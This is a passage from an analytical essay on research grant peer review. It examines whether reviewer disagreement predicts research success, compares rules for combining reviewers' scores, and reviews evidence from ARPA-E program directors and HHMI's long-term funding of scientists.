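A better average predicted more citations, but neither measure of disagreement had a detectable effect. The result for the average fits Li and Agha's study of NIH grants. According to Clancy's *What does peer review know?*, they compared grants from the same year and panel whose investigators had similar records, and found that the grants with better scores tended to produce more very highly cited papers. But Barnett and colleagues mention several large studies that found only a weak relationship between average scores and citations, or none.

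The result for disagreement is fairly informative when disagreement is mild but not when it is strong. For a standard deviation of 1.0 rather than 0, the same equation predicts anywhere from about a quarter as many citations to 15 times as many. Few funded applications can have had scores that varied that much.

### The contested proposals that are missing

In this sample, a large spread in scores mostly meant that one reviewer had given a poor score. The standard deviation of an application's scores correlated at 0.80 with its worst score and only 0.05 with its best. Because the scale has a ceiling, highly rated applications have little room for any other kind of split. An application with one enthusiast and several doubters would have had too poor an average to win funding, so it would not have been in the study.

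A lone detractor may have found a flaw that the other reviewers missed, while a lone supporter may have seen a possibility they overlooked. Either may also just be an unusually harsh or generous reviewer. People who want funders to take more chances on contested work are usually thinking of proposals with a lone supporter.

A study of funded projects could miss the value of disagreement, as the invented example below shows. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals of each kind and funds every proposal with an average of 1.8 or better.

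| Scores from ten reviewers (1 is best) | Mean | Standard deviation | Funded? | Breakthroughs if all 100 went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 1.6s | 1.6 | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Nine 1.3s and one 4.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Yes | 2 |
| Ten 2.8s | 2.8 | 0 | No | 1 |
| One 1.0 and nine 3.0s | 2.8 | 0.6 | No | 6 |

A researcher who follows the funded projects will correctly find that disagreement makes no difference among them. But the most valuable group is the projects with a single enthusiast, and none of those was funded. The study would give the same result if we swapped the last two numbers, so that lone enthusiasts were usually wrong.

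### Rare successes are easy to miss

Even for the projects it followed, the study measured typical results better than extreme ones, because it used logarithms of the citation totals, which shrink the largest values. Barnett and colleagues first added 0.1 to every total, since a third of the projects had no citations and zero has no logarithm. Suppose ten projects whose reviewers agreed each have a citation total of 1. Of ten contested projects, nine have 0.5 and one has 34, the second-highest total in the study. The contested projects average 3.85, nearly four times as much as the others. If we instead add 0.1 to each total, average the logarithms and convert the result back, the contested group comes out at only 0.8, below the other group's 1.

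Using logarithms made statistical sense, because a few projects would otherwise have dominated the results. But if research payoffs are heavy-tailed, those few projects also account for most of the value.

Barnett and colleagues checked whether contested projects had more varied outcomes, as we would expect if they were gambles that produce more failures and more big successes. Their scatter plots showed no such pattern. In a revised version of the paper, they added a test using the interquartile range, the gap between the project a quarter of the way up the ranking and the one three quarters up. This gap shrank somewhat as disagreement increased.

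This is evidence against the idea that contested projects are generally bigger gambles. However, the interquartile range does not measure how far the top quarter of projects rise above the rest. Barnett and colleagues chose it because the standard deviation depended heavily on one project with a citation total of 104, but a funder looking for breakthroughs hopes to find projects like that one.

The sample was also too small to compare rates of rare success. Suppose 1% of ordinary projects produce a breakthrough but 3% of the most contested quarter do. That quarter contains 57 projects, so we would expect fewer than two breakthroughs, with an 18% chance of none. The study may also have missed later successes, because it counted only papers listed in final reports, which applicants submitted on average about five years after the review.

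### Papers whose reviewers disagreed

Conferences with open reviews publish the scores of both rejected and accepted papers, so researchers can study disagreement there on a larger scale. The results may not carry over to proposals, because reviewers of papers judge finished work and so face less uncertainty about whether a project will succeed.

*The Citations of Papers with Conflicting Reviews and Confident Reviewers* (He and Chen, 2019) studied the 489 papers submitted to ICLR in 2017. Among accepted papers, those with higher ratings tended to get more citations, but disagreement between reviewers did not predict citations.

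Fan Huang's *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) similarly found almost no correlation between reviewers' disagreement about a paper and how far the paper redirected later research. It measured redirection by comparing a paper's place among the work it builds on with its place among the work that builds on it. Among 8,586 accepted ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, this measure had a correlation of −0.005 with the variance of reviewers' scores and −0.003 with their range.

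That null result would be more convincing if the measure correlated with the average score, but that correlation was also −0.003. The measure may capture something reviewers do not try to judge, or it may be too crude. It uses only citations between ICLR papers, and it ranked one winner of ICLR's Best Paper award at the 26th percentile.

Reviewer disagreement is more positively associated with citations in studies that include rejected papers. He and Chen found that disagreement predicted citations among rejected papers with more than ten citations, but ratings did not. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) grouped accepted and rejected ICLR papers from 2017 to 2019 by the variance of their scores. Groups with more varied scores tended to have higher average citations.

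We would expect this difference if acceptance screens out the contested papers that matter most, but both positive results are weak. Fewer than 300 of the 2017 submissions were rejected, and He and Chen's result covers only those that later gathered more than ten citations. That leaves out the contested papers that nobody cited, and a funder would have to pay for those failures too. Wang and colleagues did not adjust for a paper's average score or its year. They collected citations in January 2020, when the 2017 papers had been open to citation for about two years longer than the 2019 papers. A few highly cited papers could also have raised a group's average.

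Even the findings about average scores differ between conferences. Cortes and Lawrence found that at NeurIPS 2014, scores correlated with citations among rejected papers but not accepted ones. A study of ICLR by He and Chen found the reverse. Neither pattern is a safe basis for conclusions about reviewer disagreement until someone replicates it.

### Harsh reviews and later citations

Severe criticism may also be a sign of an important paper. In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 8,000 papers that *Nature Communications* published between 2017 and 2024. They used an AI model to split the reviews into separate comments and rate each from 1 to 10 for the severity of the problem it raised, its intellectual quality, and the work the authors did in response.

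They then compared these ratings with each paper's citations in its first three years, adjusting for features such as team size, year and number of reviewers. An extra point of average severity was associated with about 4% more citations, an extra point of comment quality with 5%, and an extra point of revision work with 10%. The relationship with severity was clearest for criticism of a paper's novelty, analysis or concepts, and was absent for criticism of its methods.

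Among papers with three reviewers in the first round, those that received more severe criticism on average were also more likely to have at least one reviewer who differed clearly from the others. This doesn't show that contested papers have more impact, because the regressions relate citations to severity, not to disagreement. These relationships are so weak that disagreement could be correlated with severity, and severity with citations, without disagreement predicting citations at all.

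Selection could also have created the result. Suppose an editor rates a paper's importance from 1 to 10 and accepts the paper if that rating is at least 3 points higher than the severity of its reviews. A paper with a severity of 2 then needs an importance of 5, but a paper with a severity of 6 needs 9. Among accepted papers, the harshly reviewed ones will be more important on average, even if severity and importance are unrelated among all submissions.

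The same thing could happen with split scores if editors demand more of a paper that one reviewer dislikes. A study of accepted papers can therefore overstate the value of disagreement as well as understate it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from published papers alone whether stricter review causes greater impact. Authors may also improve their papers when they respond to criticism, which would help explain why revision had the strongest relationship with citations.

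### Rejected work that later won prizes

Stories like Capecchi's show that expert reviewers can reject an excellent idea for reasons that seem sensible at the time. They don't show how often rejected or contested ideas succeed.

To find how often contested projects succeed, we would need to know how many failed. If 50 projects won prizes after hostile reviews, the success rate is 5% when 1,000 projects had such reviews and 0.05% when 100,000 did. We would also need the success rate for projects that reviewers liked. Some good ideas may also have disappeared because nobody tried them, and we have no stories about those.

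Many of the stories, including Capecchi's, are not even about disagreement, so they tell us nothing about how proposals with split scores turn out.

Fan Huang's data show how a collection of such cases could mislead. Accepted and rejected ICLR papers had almost the same average on a measure of how much a paper redirected later research, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the top tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. Yet someone arguing that reviewers overlook the best work could draw many examples from the 1,119 top-tenth papers that had weak or contested reviews, 84% of which ICLR rejected. These figures cover only papers for which Huang could calculate the measure. About 71% of all the rejected papers never reappeared on a preprint server or at another indexed venue, so we cannot tell what they would have achieved.

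### A study that could answer the question

Azoulay and Greenblatt say that the ideal data for studying peer review and risk would include reviewers' scores and later results for every proposal, funded or not. Studying contested proposals would require each reviewer's individual scores, which NIH destroys. A funder could keep these scores and remove the reviewers' names. It should also record scores from before any discussion.

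Barnett and colleagues suggest recording what reviewers disagree about. They think disagreement about a project's goals is more likely to indicate a possible high return than disagreement about its methods, which may mean the study cannot work. A single overall score combines both kinds of disagreement.

Following unfunded proposals would show which ones found money elsewhere and what came of them. But many projects never happen without a grant, and those that do may have applicants who are unusually determined or better connected. So the funder would also have to support some proposals that it would normally reject. ARPA-E's program directors already fund some projects against reviewers' scores, but they choose the ones they believe in, so the results partly reflect their judgment.

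Choosing at random would avoid this problem. The funder could take proposals with similar averages below its usual funding line, separate those with widely spread scores from those whose scores were close together, and fund some from each group at random. It would need both groups for comparison, because contested proposals might do well only because good projects are common just below the line. Barnett and colleagues mention a proposed system that funds every application with agreed high scores, then distributes the rest of the budget at random among those that divided reviewers but had some strong support. That system would produce no results for uncontested proposals with the same averages as the contested ones.

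The funder should decide in advance what counts as a major success, such as a paper among the most cited 1% in its field after ten years, or a result that experts who have not seen the original scores call a breakthrough. It should then compare how often each group produces a major success and how well each group's typical project does.

Comparing contested with uncontested projects would take a lot of grants. If 2% of the uncontested projects and 4% of the contested ones had a major success, the funder would need about 1,100 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If success were defined more loosely, so that 10% of uncontested and 20% of contested projects met the definition, about 200 in each group would be enough. A large agency, or several funders working together, could fund enough projects for the smaller study within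 a few years, but would have to wait much longer to see how the projects turned out.

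## Which way of combining scores suits research with rare large successes?

The average score is the best guide if reviewers differ only by chance. But if each reviewer may be right about a different possible outcome, and a few large successes account for most of the value of research, a funder should convert each score into the payoff it implies and average the payoffs. Real disagreement includes both chance differences and differences of this second kind, and nobody has measured the proportions well, so the case for moving far from the average score is weak.

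### Two explanations for the same scores

The examples below use a scale from 1 to 9 on which 9 is best, the reverse of NIH's.

Suppose a project has one true value, X, and each of k reviewers sees it with a normally distributed error of the same typical size. How well a given X fits the scores then depends on the sum of the squared errors. If x is a reviewer's score and m is the average, that sum has two parts:

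Σ(x − X)² = k(m − X)² + Σ(x − m)²

Only k(m − X)² depends on X, the project's true value. The other part measures the spread of the scores and is the same whatever X is, so it doesn't help estimate X. Scores of 9, 9, 4, 4 and 4 are therefore evidence of a true value near 6, exactly as five 6s would be.

Linton (2016), in *Improving the Peer review process*, argues that funders should use the spread of reviewers' scores as well as the average. In a magazine article on the same idea, Linton gives an example from cancer research. Some researchers think that tumors get their blood supply by making the body grow new vessels, while others think that tumors form vessel-like structures of their own. On a panel balanced between the two schools, each would mark down the other's proposals, and neither's would average high enough to win funding.

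Suppose two reviewers give a project a 9 and three give it a 4 because they disagree about which of two theories is right. The average is 6, a score none of them thinks the project deserves. If each extra point doubles a project's value, so that a 4 is worth 8, a 7 is worth 64 and a 9 is worth 256, and the five reviewers are equally likely to be right, the project's expected value is (2 × 256 + 3 × 8)/5, or about 107. A project with five 7s is worth 64. The contested project is the better choice although its average is a full point lower, and it remains so as long as its supporters have more than a 23% chance of being right.

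Doubling is an assumption, but it has some support. In Barnett and colleagues' study of funded projects, an average score half a point better on a five-point scale was associated with about 1.9 times as many citations. That half point is the same share of the scale as one point on the scale used here.

### Six rules and four proposals

The table applies six rules to four invented proposals. Each proposal has five scores, so the upper quartile is the second-highest score. The variance bonus adds 0.1 points for each unit of variance. The last column averages the payoffs, which again double with each point of score. The winner under each rule is in bold.

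| Scores | Mean | Median | Upper quartile | Highest | Mean plus bonus | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | **7.0** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 64 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | **8** | 8 | 8 | **7.4** | 103 |
| 9, 9, 4, 4, 4 | 6.0 | 4 | **9** | **9** | 6.6 | **107** |
| 9, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.6 | 6 | 6 | **9** | 6.7 | 77 |

Ranking by the mean makes sense if reviewers' errors cancel out and a project's value rises linearly with its score. But it ranks the wrong proposal first here if reviewers disagree for principled reasons and payoffs double.

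The median suits a panel on which extreme scores are usually mistakes, because one hostile or careless reviewer can barely move it. It protects the proposal with a single 2, even if the reviewer who gave that score found a fatal flaw. It also gives a minority of supporters no influence, so the proposal with two 9s comes last. For an idea that only a minority believes in, the median is therefore worse than the average, although critics of averaging sometimes suggest it to prevent one bad review from sinking a proposal.

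A funder who ranks by the highest score assumes that a lone supporter may have seen what everyone else missed. This is a numerical version of a champion rule, and it ranks a proposal scored 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1 equal to one with two 9s. Ranking by the upper quartile is a compromise that requires a second strong supporter on a panel of five. It still ignores how low the other three scores are, so it can rank a proposal too high when the critics are right.

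A variance bonus rewards spread in the scores as a sign of a possible large success, whether the unusual scores are high or low. In the table, it favors the proposal with one detractor but still ranks both proposals with a minority of supporters below the one with five 7s.

Averaging payoffs uses all the scores and gives high ones more weight, but the funder has to know how steeply payoffs rise with score and how likely each reviewer is to be right. If the scores differ only by chance, a funder using this rule would choose the proposal with the lowest average of the four, which is probably the worst. The ranking is nearly the same as with the mean if an extra point adds only a few percent to the payoff, but it depends almost entirely on the highest scores if an extra point multiplies the payoff a thousandfold.

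### High scores are often lucky

A highest-score rule favors proposals that more people have read. Suppose reviewers' errors have a variance of 2, as in the earlier worked example on noise. The highest of three scores will then be about 1.2 points above the true value on average, and the highest of ten about 2.2 points above it. Some funders vary the number of reviewers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private Danish science funder, gives each proposal at least two reviewers, and the average is about three.

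A real scale has a maximum score, so many proposals would tie instead. If every reviewer gave a 9 to one proposal in ten at random, 27% of proposals would get at least one 9 from three reviewers, and 65% would get at least one from ten. A funder with enough money for a tenth of the proposals could not use their highest scores to choose among those tied at 9.

Winning proposals also tend to have lucky scores under any rule, so even a high average needs the discount described earlier. Relying on one extreme score makes the problem worse. If true values have a variance of 1, the three rules correlate with the true value as follows.

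| | Mean | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Ten reviewers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

So if disagreement is pure noise, taking the highest of ten scores is no better than averaging three.

Records from the Novo Nordisk Foundation suggest that top scores deserve particular caution. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted between 2012 and 2018. They measured how closely each reviewer's publications matched the proposal's title and summary, and counted the closest quarter as expert reviews. They compared the scores with what the funded projects had produced by the end of 2023.

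Only the experts' scores clearly predicted results. When an expert placed a proposal lower by one fifth of the ranking, the project produced about 20% fewer papers and received 63% fewer citations. Experts' poor scores were more accurate than other reviewers' poor scores, but their very best scores were less accurate. A highest-score rule would therefore rely on experts' judgments where they make their largest errors. Franzoni and colleagues add that averaging several experts' scores would remove random errors but not shared optimism.

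One possible reason is that experts gave better scores overall, so their top scores were less selective. Another is that they favored risky projects that could have succeeded greatly. Franzoni and colleagues measured error as the distance between a project's rank by score and its rank by results. Suppose an expert gives top scores to ten projects, of which nine fail and one transforms a field. Those scores would look very inaccurate by this measure, though funding all ten might be an excellent decision. The researchers found that experts did not generally favor novel proposals, but a proposal can be risky without being novel, so experts may still have favored risky ones.

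The estimates also depend on a statistical correction, because rejected projects have no results. The correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win funding but is otherwise unrelated to how the projects turn out.

### How large should a variance bonus be?

If payoffs multiply by g with each point and reviewers' principled views follow a normal distribution, a contested proposal has the same expected payoff as an undisputed one that scores

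mean + (ln g / 2) × variance.

When payoffs double with each point, the bonus is about 0.35 points per unit of variance. That is too much if part of the variance is noise. In the earlier worked example, at most 30% of the variance between reviewers of the same proposal could come from principled disagreement. If the share were 30% for every proposal, the right bonus would be about 0.10 points per unit of variance.

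A funder also has to measure the variance, which is hard with three scores. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)) times the true value, where n is the number of reviewers. The error is about 50% of the true value with three reviewers, 24% with ten and 13% with thirty.

The relative error in the variance itself is about twice as large. With three reviewers and a true variance of 2, a bonus of 0.1 points per unit of variance adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points to a proposal's total. The average already has a standard error of 0.82, so this does little harm. A bonus of 0.35 adds 0.7, nearly as much noise as the average contains. Funders with three reviewers per proposal can therefore avoid adding much noise only by keeping the bonus so small that it seldom matters.

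There is a stranger problem, which more reviewers would not solve. Under a variance bonus, a reviewer can help a proposal by giving it a lower score. With a bonus of 0.1, scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 produce a total of 8.38. If the detractor changes the 2 to a 1, the average falls by 0.2 but the variance rises from 7.84 to 10.24, and the total becomes 8.42. In general, this happens when a score is more than 1/(2b) points below the average, where b is the bonus per unit of variance. With b = 0.1 the distance is five points, so few scores qualify. With b = 0.35 it is only 1.4 points, and ordinary critics would often raise a proposal's rank by disliking it more. (Whether reviewers would exploit this is a separate question, which belongs with the other ways of gaming a reward for disagreement.)

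Averaging payoffs does not have this defect, because a lower score always means a lower payoff. A funder who wants a simpler rule could give a bonus only for scores above the average.

### What scientists say they want

The ranking experiment by Carson and colleagues, described in the first section, also measured how much weight scientists would give to the spread of a project's scores. Its 313 participants each ranked four groups of four projects. For every project, they saw 30 invented scores with their average and standard deviation.

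Participants cared mostly about the average rating, but they also favored projects whose ratings disagreed. An average one standard deviation higher raised a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. A variance one standard deviation higher raised it by 1.8 percentage points. Carson and colleagues report that participants would accept an average rating 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance.

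If each unit of variance adds 0.1 to a proposal's score, a proposal with an average of 6.8 and a variance of 3.5 scores 6.8 + 0.35 = 7.15. One with an average of 7.0 and a variance of 0.5 scores 7.0 + 0.05 = 7.05, so the contested proposal ranks higher.

However, the true rate may be lower. The published coefficients are 0.82 for the average and 0.083 for the variance, each per standard deviation. Their ratio is also 0.1, but the rate in points would be the same only if averages and variances had equal standard deviations across projects. A remark in the paper implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 for the averages, while the variances it mentions range from 2.3 to 9.5, which suggests that the variances differed much more. In the example above, the contested proposal loses if the rate is below 0.067.

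Even a bonus of 0.1 reflects cautious preferences if participants took all the disagreement as principled. It implies that each point adds about 22% to a project's payoff, so a 9 is worth only five times as much as a 1. If they assumed that 30% of the disagreement was principled, the same bonus fits payoffs that double with each point. We can't tell from their choices which assumption they made.

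Participants showed no extra preference for projects whose scores fell into two clusters, like those in Linton's cancer example. Such projects were rare in the experiment, so the estimate is imprecise. Participants did prefer projects with a few unusually high scores over others with the same average and variance.

The preference for disagreement was stronger among people who knew the subject. For a participant whose own grants were typically close to the project's topic, variance counted about a tenth as much as the average. It counted 16% as much for a participant one standard deviation closer, and had almost no weight for one who was one standard deviation further away. The pattern appeared among participants who said they always opened the project abstracts, but not among those who said they rarely or never did. Specialists may be better at recognizing when a split reflects a real dispute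 in their field. They may also be more willing to take risks with public money when it goes to their own field.

Tight budgets weakened the preference. Participants who had to drop a project tended to drop a contested one, though the dropped projects' scores were not detectably more varied than those of the projects they had never chosen.

To see how much difference these preferences would make, Carson and colleagues re-ranked four sets of scores: one from their own experiment, one from the simulated NIH panels that Pier and colleagues ran, and two from real award competitions. On average, 58% of projects changed rank, but only about 5% of funded projects would have been different using the preferences of all participants, and about 10% using those of people closer to the subject. The figure reached 20% in one set. In both real competitions, the last project to win funding would have lost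 its place to a more contested one.

Carson and colleagues also point out that funders could use variance only to break ties. In the simulated panels, five applications near the top had the same average, and variance would have separated them into three ranks. This is the most defensible use of variance so far, since it never passes over a proposal with a better average. If the variance were mostly noise, the funder would do little worse than by drawing lots.

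All these results show only what scientists prefer. The scores were invented, so they could not have predicted how any project turned out. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted completed either experiment, and those who did may have been unusually interested in reforming grant review. They also saw thirty scores per project, which made disagreement look much better established than three scores would.

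### Pricing a proposal like an option

Linton's own rule values a project like a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The holder profits if the share rises well above that price and otherwise loses at most what the option cost. Options on volatile shares are therefore worth more, and the Black-Scholes model calculates how much more. Linton puts the average score in place of the share's value and the standard deviation of the scores in place of its volatility. Under this method, the most disputed projects should sometimes beat projects with higher averages.

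The comparison works only if the funder can also stop a project partway. Suppose two projects each cost 4. One is certain to be worth 5, and the other is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. If the funder pays everything at the start, both have an expected profit of 1. Now suppose the first 1 pays for a pilot study that reveals what the project is worth before the funder spends the other 3. The safe project's profit is still 1. The funder continues the uncertain project only if the pilot shows it is worth 10, which happens half the time, so its expected profit rises to −1 + 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 2.5. A grant paid in full at the start removes this gain because the funder can no longer stop after the pilot.

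A more basic objection is that volatility describes how much a share's value may change, while the spread of scores describes how much people disagree today. As noted earlier, disagreement alone is weak evidence that a project's results could vary widely. If the reviewers in the example were split over a project that was certain to be worth 5, a pilot would gain the funder nothing, but the Black-Scholes formula would still give it a higher price.

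The formula also needs inputs that research funders don't have. They would have to decide how much money a score represents, what counts as the purchase price and when the option expires. They also couldn't estimate volatility from market prices, as traders do for shares, because proposals have no market prices. Different choices would produce different rankings, and each would look more precise than it was.

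Linton also suggests, without relying on option pricing, that a question is worth settling when schools of thought disagree on it, since following the wrong theory of tumor growth could lead doctors to treatments that make tumors more resistant. This is a good reason to fund an experiment that could decide between the theories, but a weaker reason to fund a proposal that assumes one of them, even if both proposals get equally divided scores.

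### Asking reviewers for values and chances

A funder could ask reviewers to estimate payoffs directly instead of inferring them from scores. In *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, Stephan and Franzoni (2023) propose that reviewers separately judge how valuable a project's main result would be and how likely it is, and do the same for any important by-product. A computer would then calculate the expected value. A project worth 100 with a 20% chance of success would score 20, while one worth 20 with a 90% chance would score 18. A reviewer who had to give a single overall score might dismiss the first project as unlikely to work.

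Their formula has a flaw, though. If u₁ and u₂ are the values of the main result and the by-product, and P₁ and P₂ their probabilities, they calculate

u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ + (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂.

The last term double-counts the case in which both results occur. If both are certain, the formula gives twice their combined value. The error favors safe projects, because the extra term is largest when both probabilities are high. For example, a bold project might have a main result worth 100 (20% likely) and a by-product worth 20 (50% likely), while a safe one has results worth 20 and 10 (each 90% likely). The correct totals are 30 for the bold project and 27 for the safe one, but the formula gives 42 and 51. Leaving out the last term corrects this.

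In *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Bento (2025) registered a field experiment on a form of this kind that uses the simple sum. For each of 133 proposals, three reviewers complete the funder's standard form, and a fourth reviewer starts by rating each possible outcome's value from 0 to 10 and its likelihood from 0 to 100%. Bento plans to compare which proposals would fall above a hypothetical funding line. The registration, last updated in October 2025, contains no results.

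The rankings would differ even if the new form had no effect, because the form goes to the last reviewer to join, who may differ from the first three, and because one person's judgment is noisier than the average of three. A scale from 0 to 10 also has a ceiling, so if a breakthrough is worth a thousand times as much as an ordinary result, reviewers have no practical way to record that.

### The Novo Nordisk experiment

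A stronger test would give the same proposals to panels that use different rules. The Sloan Foundation's *To investigate and experiment with alternative peer-review methods* (2021) describes a $725,614 grant for Stephan and Franzoni to work with the Novo Nordisk Foundation on a series of studies, including an experiment of this kind. They do not appear to have published its results. The study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's past reviews, described above, came out of the same grant, but it observed how reviewers scored under the existing process and did not compare decision rules.

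In December 2025, Franzoni registered a further trial, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (2025), which randomly gives reviewers a proposal either close to their own work or further from it. The reviewers predict what the project will achieve, and Franzoni will compare their predictions with its actual papers, citations and other results. She also plans to compare the average predictions of groups of different sizes with those of the best and worst individual experts. That could show how much averaging improves forecasts, although the expert who proves best in hindsight may not be the one who gave the highest score. The registration calls for at least 490 reviews and lists no results.

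## Do champions and program managers choose more unusual work?

Program managers who can overrule reviewers fund more contested proposals than a mean-score rule would, at least at ARPA-E, the US agency for speculative energy research. It is less clear that they fund more novel ones, and nobody has shown that their choices turn out better. Large venture capital firms often let one enthusiastic partner decide on very young companies, but there is little evidence on whether this leads to better investments.

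### How ARPA-E's directors used their discretion

ARPA-E's program directors see reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the directors' choices with those the scores alone would have produced. They studied 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, each with about three reviews scored from 1 to 5 (best). ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

For each program, Goldstein and Kearney identified the proposals that a mean-score rule would have selected if it had picked the same number as the directors did. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, the rule would have rejected 55%. If selection had been unrelated to scores, the figure would have been about 69%, so directors did tend to favor proposals that reviewers liked. But an extra point of average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by only 19 percentage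 points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

Directors probably departed from the ranking in some cases for variety rather than boldness, because ARPA-E encourages them to fund several technical approaches to the same problem. A program on batteries for electric vehicles, for example, included new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. A director might reasonably choose the best non-lithium proposal over the fourth-best anode proposal, even if the anode proposal scored higher. Reviewers can't make that choice because each sees only a few proposals.

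### Did they prefer contested proposals?

Among proposals with the same average, each additional point of standard deviation raised the chance of selection by 13.7 percentage points (standard error 6.6). In the same model, each additional point of average score raised it by 25.1 percentage points. A proposal that averaged 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore had about the same chance as one that averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. However, the effect of standard deviation was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews.

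The evidence about top scores is stronger. When the model included each proposal's highest and lowest scores, an extra point on the highest raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points (standard error 2), while an extra point on the lowest raised it by 3 (standard error 4). One strong supporter helped a proposal and one detractor did little harm, although the estimate for the lowest score is too imprecise to rule out a modest penalty.

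Adding the median score reduced the effect of the highest score to 5.6 points, which was no longer significant at the 5% level. But excluding proposals with fewer than three reviews made that effect larger and more significant. This second result is more informative because, with only two reviews, the median is always halfway between the highest and lowest scores, so those proposals can't be used to tell which of the three matters.

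We can't tell from this whether directors deferred to the enthusiastic reviewer or just liked the same proposals. Several directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Staff also said that a director might discount a reviewer who was reviewing outside their specialty or gave everyone low scores.

### Contested proposals and novel ones

Goldstein and Kearney also looked for 15 words in the reviewers' comments, including "novel", "risky", "creative" and "impossible". Only "creative" predicted selection once they controlled for the average score. A proposal that every reviewer called creative was 38 percentage points more likely to be selected than one that no reviewer called creative (standard error 14).

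This is the main evidence that directors favored unusual ideas, and it is fragile. The word appeared in just 2% of reviews, and anyone who tests 15 words has a good chance of finding one that seems to matter. "Novel" appeared in 21% of reviews and made almost no difference (3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5). A reviewer's use of "novel" is a crude measure of novelty, but this result does not support the idea that directors sought out novel proposals that the scores had undervalued.

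ARPA-E's reviewers may not have undervalued unusual work much. Reviews that described a proposal as risky or ambitious had higher scores on average than other reviews. The agency tells applicants it wants high-risk ideas, and its reviewers may have scored accordingly. Directors might make more difference at an agency whose reviewers were more cautious.

### How the low-scoring projects turned out

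Projects from below the line did about as well as the others on early measures of progress. The table shows the results adjusted for program, type of organization and award size. "Market engagement" includes private investment, further government partnerships, new companies and commercial products.

| Outcome | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for projects below the line, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
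|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| At least one of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

These ranges are too wide to show that the two groups performed equally. A gap of 15 percentage points in patenting, in either direction, would fit the data.

The one exception to the overall pattern came when Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead of their average. Projects from below the line were then 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application. Reviewers who gave low scores may have noticed real problems. But this was the only one of 15 comparisons significant at the 5% level, and about one in twenty would reach that level by chance alone.

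A more basic problem is that nobody tracked the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down. Suppose 40% of funded projects succeeded, whether they scored above or below the line. The directors improved the portfolio if 30% of the rejected high scorers would have succeeded, but made it worse if 50% would have. We can't tell from the study which is true.

The study's follow-up also ended within six years of the first awards, while ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system, which will take decades. Publications and patents show that a project produced something, but not that it produced a breakthrough. If one in fifty of the roughly 90 low-scoring projects eventually transformed an industry, we would expect only about two such successes.

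The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) praised the directors' independence but warned that the agency's record was short. The assessment doesn't independently support Goldstein and Kearney's findings, because their analysis began as consulting work for it. They also disclose that Kearney is an investor at The Engine Ventures, which backs some of the same companies as ARPA-E. Their study is a working paper, and ARPA-E staff helped collect the data.

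### Funding people for longer

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) followed scientists for longer. It studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organization that funds biomedical scientists rather than specific projects. Universities nominate candidates and a jury chooses among them. At the time, most appointments lasted five years, and scientists could change direction without permission. Those who lost their appointments received two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

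Azoulay and colleagues compared how output changed for 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and for 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. The prize winners still depended on other funders, especially NIH. The researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier papers, NIH funding and personal characteristics, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices. Before comparing the groups, they left out 49 scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group.

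HHMI scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment. The increase was 55% for papers among the most cited 5% of their year and 97% for the most cited 1%, though the last estimate is imprecise (95% range roughly 23% to 215%). Their output began to diverge from the comparison group's only four or five years after appointment, so the ARPA-E study may have ended too soon to detect a similar effect.

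HHMI scientists also had more failures. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers that did worse, for their year, than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and found about 35% more of them. They take this as a sign that the scientists took more risks. But some of the increase comes from publishing more. By one of their methods, the scientists had 37% more failures and 25% more papers, so the share of papers that failed rose by only about a tenth. By the same method, papers in the top 1% more than doubled, so higher output can't explain most of that gain.

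The scientists' topics also changed, though not dramatically. The keywords on their papers were about 3% newer on average and overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier work. NIH reviewers gave their grant applications worse scores than the prize winners' applications. The reviewers could have disliked their more exploratory projects, or people with secure funding could put less effort into applications.

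HHMI changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered. It chose people with outstanding records, gave them more money and detailed feedback, and was lenient at first. About 15% lost their appointments at the first review and 28% at the second. A scientist's output predicted the decision only at the second review. Azoulay and colleagues think these incentives explain most of the effect, but they can't rule out that the jury recognized scientists who were about to do bolder work anyway. HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than those funded by NIH.

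I think this is fairly good evidence that long, tolerant funding helps proven scientists produce more major papers. It provides little evidence about whether one person should choose grants, because HHMI used a panel.

### Champions in venture capital

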